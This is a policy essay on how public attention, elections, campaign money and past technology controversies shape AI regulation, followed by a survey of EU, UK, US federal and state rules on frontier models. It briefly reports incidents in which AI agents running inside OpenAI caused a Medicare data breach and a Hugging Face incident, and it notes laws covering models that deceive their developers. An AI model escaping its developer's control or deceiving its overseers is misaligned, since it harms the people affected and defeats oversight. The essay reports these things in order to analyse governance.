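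Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". People who oppose a data centre can attend planning meetings and vote out officials. Data centres also use a lot of electricity, which connects them to the cost of living, the issue voters care about most. In November 2025 Georgia's voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity prices with Democrats, by more than 20 points each, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres featured heavily. The result was not purely about AI, though, because customers were also paying for two expensive nuclear reactors.

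Jobs could become an equally strong issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Jobs also already account for much of the growth in parliamentary debate about AI. So far, though, most people who fear losing work to AI have not lost it. Harm to children affects fewer families but has victims whom the public can name. In September 2025, parents whose teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to the US Senate, and few politicians of either party want to be seen opposing them.

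Extinction lacks these political advantages because it is not tied to a particular place, does not raise monthly bills and has so far had no victims. The 35 per cent who told AP-NORC that AI was among their most important issues include people worried about data centres, jobs and children, so the share who vote with extinction in mind must be smaller, and is probably much smaller. But someone who opposes a data centre because of its noise can end up supporting the same limits as someone who fears superintelligence. That makes a coalition possible, though perhaps a fragile one, because a company that built a quiet data centre with its own power station would satisfy the neighbours without making its models any safer.

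News coverage shows a similar division. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied 12,385 articles about harm from AI that news outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o to sort the harms into seven categories, and an article could fall into several. Of the US articles, 37 per cent covered social, economic or environmental harm, and 31 per cent covered deliberate misuse. Discrimination, misinformation, and the failures and limitations of AI systems each appeared in about 20 per cent.

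That last category includes both extinction and chatbots that ignore their own rules, so the share for extinction alone was below 20 per cent. The category that includes loss of human agency, the closest match to gradual disempowerment, received the least attention in all six countries. These figures predate the warnings of September 2026 and most of the opposition to data centres, so the balance has probably changed.

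Right-leaning American outlets gave more attention to misuse than left-leaning ones (43 per cent of articles against 36) and less to social and economic harm (26 per cent against 37). Some of the misuse that right-leaning outlets described was political, such as governments making AI "woke". Their coverage of the safety of AI systems included warnings that AI could annihilate humankind, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on models that were unreliable or easy to manipulate. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but did not count how common it was. Still, it suggests that fear of extinction did not begin as a cause of the left.

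In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. This is an opportunity for politicians looking for a new cause, but a problem for voters who care about AI, because they can express a preference by voting only if the candidates disagree.

### Political committees and their money

People with a financial interest in AI treated the midterms as important well before most voters did. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in initial commitments. It supports a single, light set of national rules and opposes stricter state laws. Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI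 safeguards. In November 2026, however, Brockman also proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored a law on frontier model safety and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that does business with the immigration authorities. This was a sensible way to reach Manhattan Democrats but had very little to do with frontier model safety. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same method in 2024, when its committees spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, largely on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency.

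This choice of subject is evidence of how much voters care about AI. Professional campaigners test their messages, and if attacking AI regulation won votes, they would presumably do it openly. Their silence suggests that they consider regulation too popular to attack, AI too unimportant to voters to mention, or both. It also limits what a race won by such a committee can show about public opinion, because voters may not have known that AI was involved. The money can still affect policy. A member of Congress who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide that a bill on AI is not worth the trouble, whatever the polls show.

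Money from the pro-safety side can also make the choice less clear to voters. In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First spent more than $1 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in a Democratic primary in March 2026. Her challenger, Nida Allam, criticised her for benefiting from an AI company's money. Foushee narrowly won. A voter who wanted strict control of AI could reasonably have supported either candidate, so the result is almost no evidence of how many such voters there were.

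### What the midterms can show

On 3 November Americans voted for all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Each voter had to express a view of the economy, a war, the president and everything else by choosing one name from a short list. The results are therefore not clearly a better guide to public opinion than polls, even though votes, unlike poll answers, have consequences.

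Many voters had made up their minds for reasons unrelated to AI. Peoples and Sanders (2026) report in *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* that in mid-October about 8 in 10 registered voters disapproved of how Trump was handling the cost of living, and only about a third viewed him favourably. About three-quarters of Democratic voters thought it extremely important to vote, compared with roughly 6 in 10 Republicans. Phillips (2026) reports in *The top issues in the midterms* that 66 per cent of registered voters believed Trump was using the presidency to enrich himself. Corruption was another major theme of the elections, and Democrats spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements about it.

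The president's party lost House seats in all but two of the midterm elections from 1946 to 2022, and nearly all of those elections took place before most people had heard of AI. The number of seats Republicans lost or kept in 2026 therefore does not show whether voters rejected or approved of Trump's AI policy.

AI could still have changed the result in a few places. Suppose the issue decided the votes of 3 per cent of voters in a district, and two-thirds of them chose the candidate who wanted stricter rules. That candidate would gain 2 per cent of the vote and the opponent 1 per cent, a net advantage of one percentage point. This would matter in a very close race but not in most others. It would also be almost impossible to distinguish from the effect of a better candidate or bad weather on polling day.

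A leader who wanted to know what voters think would learn more from other kinds of evidence. In a local referendum on a data centre, people vote on a single issue, although the result reveals little about their views on extinction. Researchers can also show people pairs of imaginary candidates with randomly varied policies, and measure how many votes a promise to regulate AI wins or loses when everything else is equal.

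## How public attention has shaped policy on earlier technologies

In 2026 most Americans worried about AI but gave it much less priority than the cost of living. People once had similar worries about nuclear fallout, new medicines and the gas in aerosol cans, and governments eventually acted on all three. What governments did depended partly on how much attention the public paid and partly on what officials, scientists and companies had already prepared.

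### How issues gain and lose attention

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and campaigners care about a problem. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the problem ends up with only occasional attention. Downs thought problems were usually worse before the public noticed them than afterwards, as with poverty in the United States. AI is probably an exception, because the systems become more capable every year regardless of public attention.

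Downs relied on his own impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, after which activity fell. But in the areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. A burst of attention can therefore leave behind agencies that carry on when the public loses interest. The measure is crude, since a government can rearrange its offices without changing what they do. Still, Britain's AI Security Institute fits the pattern. Rishi Sunak funded it around the time of the Bletchley summit, and it kept testing models while later summits turned to other subjects.

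Attention alone does not produce a law. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that three things have to come together: a problem that officials notice, a workable solution, and politicians with a reason to adopt it. He called the short period when this is possible a policy window. Most windows close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that someone may have to prepare the solution in advance, because attention often fades before anyone can design one. Kingdon's idea is popular partly because it is flexible, but a theory that is too loose can explain any law after it has passed. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, also acknowledge complaints that researchers use the same terms to mean different things.

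Policy windows often open after a focusing event. Thomas Birkland defines this as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field, but not all of them changed the law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over cleaning up oil spills. According to Birkland, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less policy change because its effects were harder to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

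School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that on very divisive subjects, each side rushes to promote its own account and crowd out the other's. It also argues that Covid-19 did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it spread over months and experts had expected something like it. Gradual disempowerment by AI would fit the definition even less well, since there might never be a day when everybody noticed it. The Medicare breach was sudden enough, but OpenAI knew about it for roughly a month before telling the Australian government.

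Between such events, policy can stay the same for decades. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes what Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones identified as "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who decides it. Companies often do well under such arrangements. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of workers can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely notices the rules, so parties and legislatures mostly stayed out and managers had great influence. The book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

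The comparison can't isolate the effect of public attention, because issues that interest voters may also be simpler or divide companies more, and either would weaken business's influence. Culpepper himself stresses such divisions in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021). When the British government decided to restructure large banks after the financial crisis, each bank fought over its own problems, which made it easier for ministers to play them off against one another. AI companies are also divided in 2026, with some funding campaigns against strict rules and others funding campaigns for them.

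### Why prevention wins few votes

Rare catastrophes are also easily neglected, a problem the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the "tragedy of the uncommons". People usually judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, and they have no example of human extinction to remember. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, an effect Wiener calls mass numbing. The threat of punishment does little to deter people from causing a disaster if no courts would survive it.

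The public often worries more than experts do about familiar risks. In the late 1980s, for example, Americans ranked hazardous waste sites among their top environmental health concerns, while specialists at the Environmental Protection Agency did not consider the sites a high concern. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. AI fits this pattern only partly, because most of the public is also worried about it but ranks other issues higher.

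Votes give more direct evidence about prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage for 3,141 US counties and similar areas, leaving out Alaska. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. Their basic model was

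incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × its previous vote share

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as one always voting Republican, and the year effect accounts for national changes, such as a recession. The model therefore tests whether the president's party did unusually well in a county after it received unusually large sums. Healy and Malhotra measured damage and spending in dollars per person over the three years before each election, then added one and took the logarithm.

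In a version of the model that also controlled for earlier preparedness spending, the coefficient on relief spending (β₂) was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points, at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The coefficient on preparedness spending (β₃) was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Presidents seem to have responded to these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 over time. The $15 is an average for projects that governments chose to fund, which probably included some of the best ones, so an additional dollar might prevent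 less damage.

The study cannot rule out other explanations. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, so politics influenced the spending as well as being influenced by it, although the model controls for previous votes. Voters may also care less about timing than about who gets the money. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into payments to individuals and help for whole communities, such as clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes. That is discouraging for AI safety, because a testing institute makes no payments to individuals.

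Other research is more hopeful. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino, who found that people oppose spending on preparedness mainly because they don't know its advantages, not because they have never experienced a disaster. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that voters value preparedness more than legislators think. These findings can be compatible with the election results, because a voter may want better flood defences without knowing whether the president paid for any. A leader who wanted credit for preventing an AI disaster would have to explain repeatedly, before anything went wrong, what the government had done.

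### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen about 85 miles away, one of whom died. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and in 1959 strontium-90 began to appear in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) recounts how a campaign group called SANE bought newspaper advertisements and filled Madison Square Garden. By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt to testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun the year before. Officials still worried about the wrong kind of alarm, and Eisenhower's civil defence director complained to the cabinet that the film *On the Beach*, in which nuclear war wipes out humanity, left audiences feeling hopeless.

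The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961. President John F. Kennedy, unsettled by protests, waited eight months before ordering American tests in the atmosphere, according to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*. He then took an unusually personal part in seeking a treaty. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Kennedy used Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE, as a go-between. Cousins met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for more than three hours in December 1962 and for six hours in April 1963, when the talks had stalled over how many inspections each side would allow. He also helped draft the speech in which Kennedy announced a halt to American tests in the atmosphere.

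The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It allowed tests underground, which removed the need to agree on inspections. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Historians disagree about how much the public mattered. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that public opinion alone probably would not have produced the treaty, and gives more weight to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's need to relieve the Soviet economy. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that American negotiators considered world opinion, but also pressure from allies and the spread of nuclear weapons. Perhaps the crisis added urgency to a treaty that the public had made attractive. Leaders mattered under either explanation, because they had to accept a partial ban when a full one was out of reach.

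The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout but not the arms race, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after it than before. Few people objected. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans called war, especially nuclear war, the country's most urgent problem. Boyer reports that by 1965 only 16 per cent did. The Student Peace Union, which had once drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in 1964 and disbanded.

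### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating American drug companies since 1959, mainly because of their prices. By June 1962 a Senate committee had cut much of what he wanted out of his bill. In July *The Washington Post* reported how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market, and newspapers showed readers the children abroad whom the drug had harmed. President Kennedy, who had given Kefauver little help until then, called for a stronger law. Congress passed one unanimously, and Kennedy signed it that October.

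Kefauver's bill was the prepared solution that Kingdon's account requires, but it didn't fit the problem very well. The law's main innovation was to make companies prove that a new drug worked, but thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had blocked it using the existing safety rules. Other parts of the law, such as the requirement that patients consent to taking experimental drugs, were more relevant, because American doctors had given thalidomide to thousands of people in loosely run trials. The final law left out Kefauver's proposals on prices.

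Economists still argue about the result. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, with little benefit to patients. His critics replied that the fall had begun before 1962, and that a count of new drugs does not show how many of them are useless. Most rich countries now require companies to show that new drugs work, so their governments seem to have decided that the requirement is worth having fewer new drugs.

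### Recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to move genes between species. Some feared that they might accidentally create dangerous bacteria, and in July 1974 eleven of them, led by Paul Berg, publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the risk, including using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded.

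Most of the public had barely heard of the subject when the scientists acted, and no president took a leading part. Public attention came later and achieved less than the scientists had. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977, but none passed. As experiments continued without accidents, officials relaxed the rules.

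People who trust AI developers to restrain themselves can reasonably cite Asilomar, where experts recognised a possible danger early, paused their work and wrote rules that their colleagues largely followed. But they gave up little by pausing for a few months, because there was hardly any industry yet. One agency also funded much of the American research and could withdraw the money. The episode shows that scientists can coordinate when caution requires little sacrifice, but it doesn't show that their rules would have prevented a catastrophe, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than they had feared.

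Twenty years later, the European public reacted very differently to genetic engineering. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of telling them that beef was safe. Genetically modified (GM) soya from the United States arrived later that year. It was not known to have harmed anyone, but people had just learned not to trust official reassurances about food. Campaigners and newspapers attacked it, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. Prime Minister Tony Blair said in 1999 that he was happy to eat GM food, but this did little to change people's minds.

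From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops because several governments insisted on stricter rules first. New laws then required companies to label GM food and trace it through the supply chain. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. European farmers still grow only very small amounts of GM crops.

People disagree about whether this was good policy. The European Commission concluded in 2010, after reviewing more than 130 research projects, that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. Supporters of the restrictions had other reasons, such as the power of seed companies and the effect on wildlife, and British field trials found fewer weeds and insects around two of the three GM crops tested. But many campaigners had warned of serious dangers to health, and those have not appeared. Sunstein and Zeckhauser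 argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people may take excessive precautions when they can easily recall a frightening event. In this case, the event was a cattle disease unrelated to GM crops.

### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and in 1978 the United States banned most sprays that used CFCs. Interest then faded, but it revived in 1985 when British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring.

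Ronald Reagan generally disliked regulation, and some of his officials opposed a strong treaty to protect the ozone layer. Newspapers ridiculed his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, after reports that he favoured hats and sunglasses as an alternative. Reagan, who had had skin cancer, supported his negotiators. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

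Regulation was part of the reason companies could replace CFCs at a bearable cost. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new limits looked unlikely. Once limits looked likely, it had a reason to resume, and a company that sold substitutes could even profit from a ban. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs and to help poorer countries pay for the change. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone over most of the world is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

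Climate change attracted wide attention in the United States at almost the same time, after the scientist James Hansen told the Senate in 1988 that warming had begun. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute then, and Democrats and Republicans increasingly disagreed about the issue. In 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to limit emissions, but the Senate never voted on it.

### Why the outcomes differed

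| Case | Visible victims | Cheaper alternative | Experts | National leader's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Fishermen; contaminated milk frightened parents | Testing underground | Divided over low doses of radiation | Decisive |
| Drug law | Thousands of children, mostly abroad | None needed, as useful drugs stayed on sale | Broadly favoured proper trials | Late but helpful |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | Mostly agreed on temporary caution | Almost none |
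| GM crops | None, but many from mad cow disease | Ordinary crops | Mostly thought approved crops safe | Weak, as ministers followed the public |
| Ozone | Few that anyone could identify | Other propellants, later new coolants | Increasingly united | Important in the United States |

Visible victims helped to bring quick action on drugs and gradually built support for a nuclear test ban, but governments acted on ozone and GM crops without such victims. It seems to have mattered more that, in every case, governments or scientists could reduce the danger, or remove the thing people feared, without giving up much that voters valued. Agreement among experts did more to make rules good than to determine whether governments made any, since Europe restricted GM crops against the advice of many scientists.

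Leaders made the most difference when a deal was possible but officials disagreed about whether to take it. Kennedy and Reagan both overcame resistance within their own governments, which neither could have delegated to an agency. At Asilomar, by contrast, a president's involvement would probably have added little except publicity.

Five well-known cases are a small sample, and a biased one, because writers remember technologies that led to a treaty or a long dispute and forget those that worried people for only a year. The cases are better for showing how public attention can shape policy than for estimating how often it does.

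### A danger that may allow no second attempt

Existential risk from AI lacks most of the conditions that helped in these cases. It has no victims yet, and experts' estimates of its probability differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Narrower AI systems might provide many of the benefits of superintelligence, but the companies racing to build it evidently do not see them as a substitute. The cases therefore suggest that AI incidents will mostly lead to rules against similar incidents. Limits on the most capable systems will come much later, if at all, unless national leaders take them up personally. Public attention may also fall as soon as governments announce something that looks like a solution, as it did after the test ban.

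Policy mistakes matter less when governments can correct them. The United States passed a drug law in 1906, strengthened it in 1938 after a medicine killed more than 100 people, and strengthened it again in 1962. Governments first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, found that this was not enough, and then agreed to eliminate them. Even the unnecessary rules on recombinant DNA did little lasting harm, because officials could relax them. After a permanent loss of control over AI, governments could not correct their mistakes this way. Wiener thinks this inability to learn from experience is a better argument for precaution than uncertainty is, since people face uncertainty about almost everything.

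Critics of GM crops also said that mistakes would be irreversible, because nobody can recall a gene that has spread in the wild. No such disaster has happened so far, and the precautions had real downsides. People who warn of irreversible harm therefore also need evidence that it is reasonably likely, and AI experts disagree about how likely it is. Wiener warns that badly chosen precautions can create new catastrophic risks. A ban on AI in democracies might be an example if other states remained free to continue developing it.

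Preparation avoids part of this dispute, because leaders can have a good law drafted, along with a list of the events that would bring it into force, without believing that an AI disaster is likely. Kefauver's bill was ready in 1962, but he had written it largely for another purpose. A government that waits for an AI emergency may likewise pass whatever bill is available.

The months after September 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. OpenAI's incidents and the public warnings preceded the call led by Finland and Norway, the Paris pledge and Burnham's proposed guardrails. All three promote testing and faster incident reporting, but none limits how capable a model may be. Burnham's firmest domestic plans concern cyberattacks, which had just disrupted a ministry. The American accord leaves the companies to police themselves, which is roughly what Culpepper's finding would suggest for an issue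 that gets limited public attention.

The companies' actions fit the forecast less well. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on capability and Anthropic delayed a training run, and Culpepper's account of business influence gives no reason to expect either. Attention also had not faded by early December, although three months is short compared with the nine years between the Pacific fallout of 1954 and the test ban. The forecast also faces an easy test, because most political arguments end in modest rules. A binding limit on the most capable models, adopted before any AI disaster with many victims, would be much stronger evidence against it.

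## What national laws and agencies can do about AI

To enforce a limit on the most capable models, a government would have to know which models exist, judge how dangerous they are and be able to stop them. National governments have eight main tools for doing parts of this, most of which they already use to regulate medicines, banks and weapons.

| Means | How it could reduce the risk | Leading example in December 2026 |
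|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish their safety plans, so others can hold them to their word | California's SB 53 |
| Incident reporting | Officials hear of failures early enough to warn others | The EU's code of practice |
| Audits | Independent experts check what developers claim | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 |
| Testing before release | Officials look for dangerous abilities before the public gets a model | Britain and the United States, with companies' consent |
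| Licensing | Developers need permission to train or release a model | China, for services open to the public |
| Liability | Developers take more care because they may have to pay damages | Lawsuits in American courts |
| Control of chips and data centres | Governments decide who gets large amounts of computing power | US export controls |
| Orders to halt | Officials stop a system already in use | The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 |

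Disclosure, incident reports and audits produce information, which reduces the risk only if somebody acts on it.

### Europe has a law and Britain does not

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer of these models must have a copyright policy, and most must keep technical documentation. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations must also evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's AI Office can impose the same duties on the developer of a smaller model it considers dangerous. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research organisation CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and finds that the EU's cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

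A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It also calls for outside evaluators, unless the developer's model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

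Under the Act, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The proposal would not change the duties for the most capable models, so it is weak evidence that Europe is retreating from regulating existential risk.

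The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and require the developer to withdraw it from the European market. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is not yet clear whether it would use them against a large company that resisted.

Britain has no dedicated AI act. Existing regulators apply existing laws, and the AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' consent. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in September that testing was "good but clearly insufficient", as Ahmed reported. In a crisis, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make emergency regulations, which lapse within 30 days unless they make new ones. They could probably use these regulations to shut down a data centre in Britain, but the data centre involved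 might well be abroad, in Virginia for example. Ministers also have no routine right to examine the model that might cause the crisis.

### Washington's two executive orders

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to CSIS, it created a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order did not stop California's SB 53 from taking effect three weeks later, or Illinois from passing a stricter law in 2026.

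The Trump administration became more interested in safety in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, said the government was studying a process to ensure that such models were released only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June made the process voluntary, so companies can choose whether to give officials early access to a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US testing institute, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

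Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes two complaints about the June order. Dean Ball, a former White House official, thought it was a step toward licensing and objected that the administration had classified the details. Dave Kasten thought its 30-day review period was a reasonable compromise, but asked what the government would learn about models that companies use internally. Anthropic had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew about it.

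The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents soon supported Kasten's concern. The agents behind them were running inside OpenAI, so a review before public release would have come too late. A government worried about loss of control needs to see models when companies first use them internally, and no voluntary agreement guarantees that access.

### Permission to release a model

A licensing system would require developers to get official approval before going ahead. China comes closest to this. Since 2023, companies there have had to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment, much of which concerns forbidden political content. The rules exempt systems not offered to the public, so they have the same gap as the American order.

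OpenAI supported licensing in 2023. Its policy blueprint of June 2026 accepts mandatory testing by CAISI but, according to Transformer, would not let the agency "approve or block deployments". Under that plan, officials who found a dangerous ability could do little except warn people. But the power to block deployments would also let them delay a useful model for months because of a test that nobody knows how to interpret. The case for licensing therefore depends partly on how good the tests are, and tests for alignment are still poor.

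A licensing system can let regulators stop a company from operating without proving a crime or waiting for a lawsuit. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road after another car had knocked her into its path. Three weeks later California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Problems with a frontier AI model would be harder for officials to detect than problems with cars on public streets, because the model can misbehave for weeks on a company's own computers.

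### The order that took two models offline

The US government has already halted a frontier model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that one company needs an export licence for a particular product. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The company disabled both models for all its customers that night (Fortune, 2026). The department withdrew the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*).

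The US government took two of the world's most capable models off the market within hours, without a new law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls. The episode suggests that governments can still restrict a model after its release, at least when the company is American, runs the model on computers it can control, and obeys.

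The order is a poor example of how to use such a power, however. The government did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders could not judge the danger or know what would resolve it. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The order also restricted who could use the models rather than how the models behaved, so a company could have complied while offering a badly misaligned model only to American users.

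### What three states have done without Washington

People who argue for involving national leaders assume that ordinary institutions will not do enough without them. American states provide a partial test, because several have passed AI laws despite the president's opposition.

California's legislature began with the strictest bill, SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. Fines for violations that caused serious harm could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for repeat offences.

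Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. He objected that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). He also asked experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles without endorsing any bill. It emphasised transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later state bills shifted from liability towards transparency. Those bills also dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

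| Law | In force | Main duties apply to | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | 15 days | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers meeting the same criteria | 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 15 days | Required every year from 2028 |

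The deadline falls to 24 hours in all three states if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California also protects whistleblowers, as Center Forward (2026) notes, but New York's legislators removed such protection from their bill.

The state fines are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. In Europe, a developer with revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion.

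SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California. A law meant to give early warning of catastrophe would be more useful if it covered near misses, as aviation reporting does.

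AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is persuasive as long as legislators do more later, because a developer can comply with a transparency law by publishing a weak safety plan and following it. According to Transformer, even the Illinois audits check only whether a company follows its own plan.

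US states also use the courts. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press. These cases concern harm to users, especially children. They may make chatbots safer, but they give developers little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages no company could pay. The European Commission dropped its plan for a separate AI liability law in 2025, but new EU product liability rules that cover software apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

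The states have shown that they can require disclosure and audits and set reporting deadlines without the president. Their record also suggests that stronger measures might need the president, because a governor who imposes a strict rule alone may lose companies to other states, and no state can control exports or see much of what intelligence agencies know.

### Whether Congress should override the states

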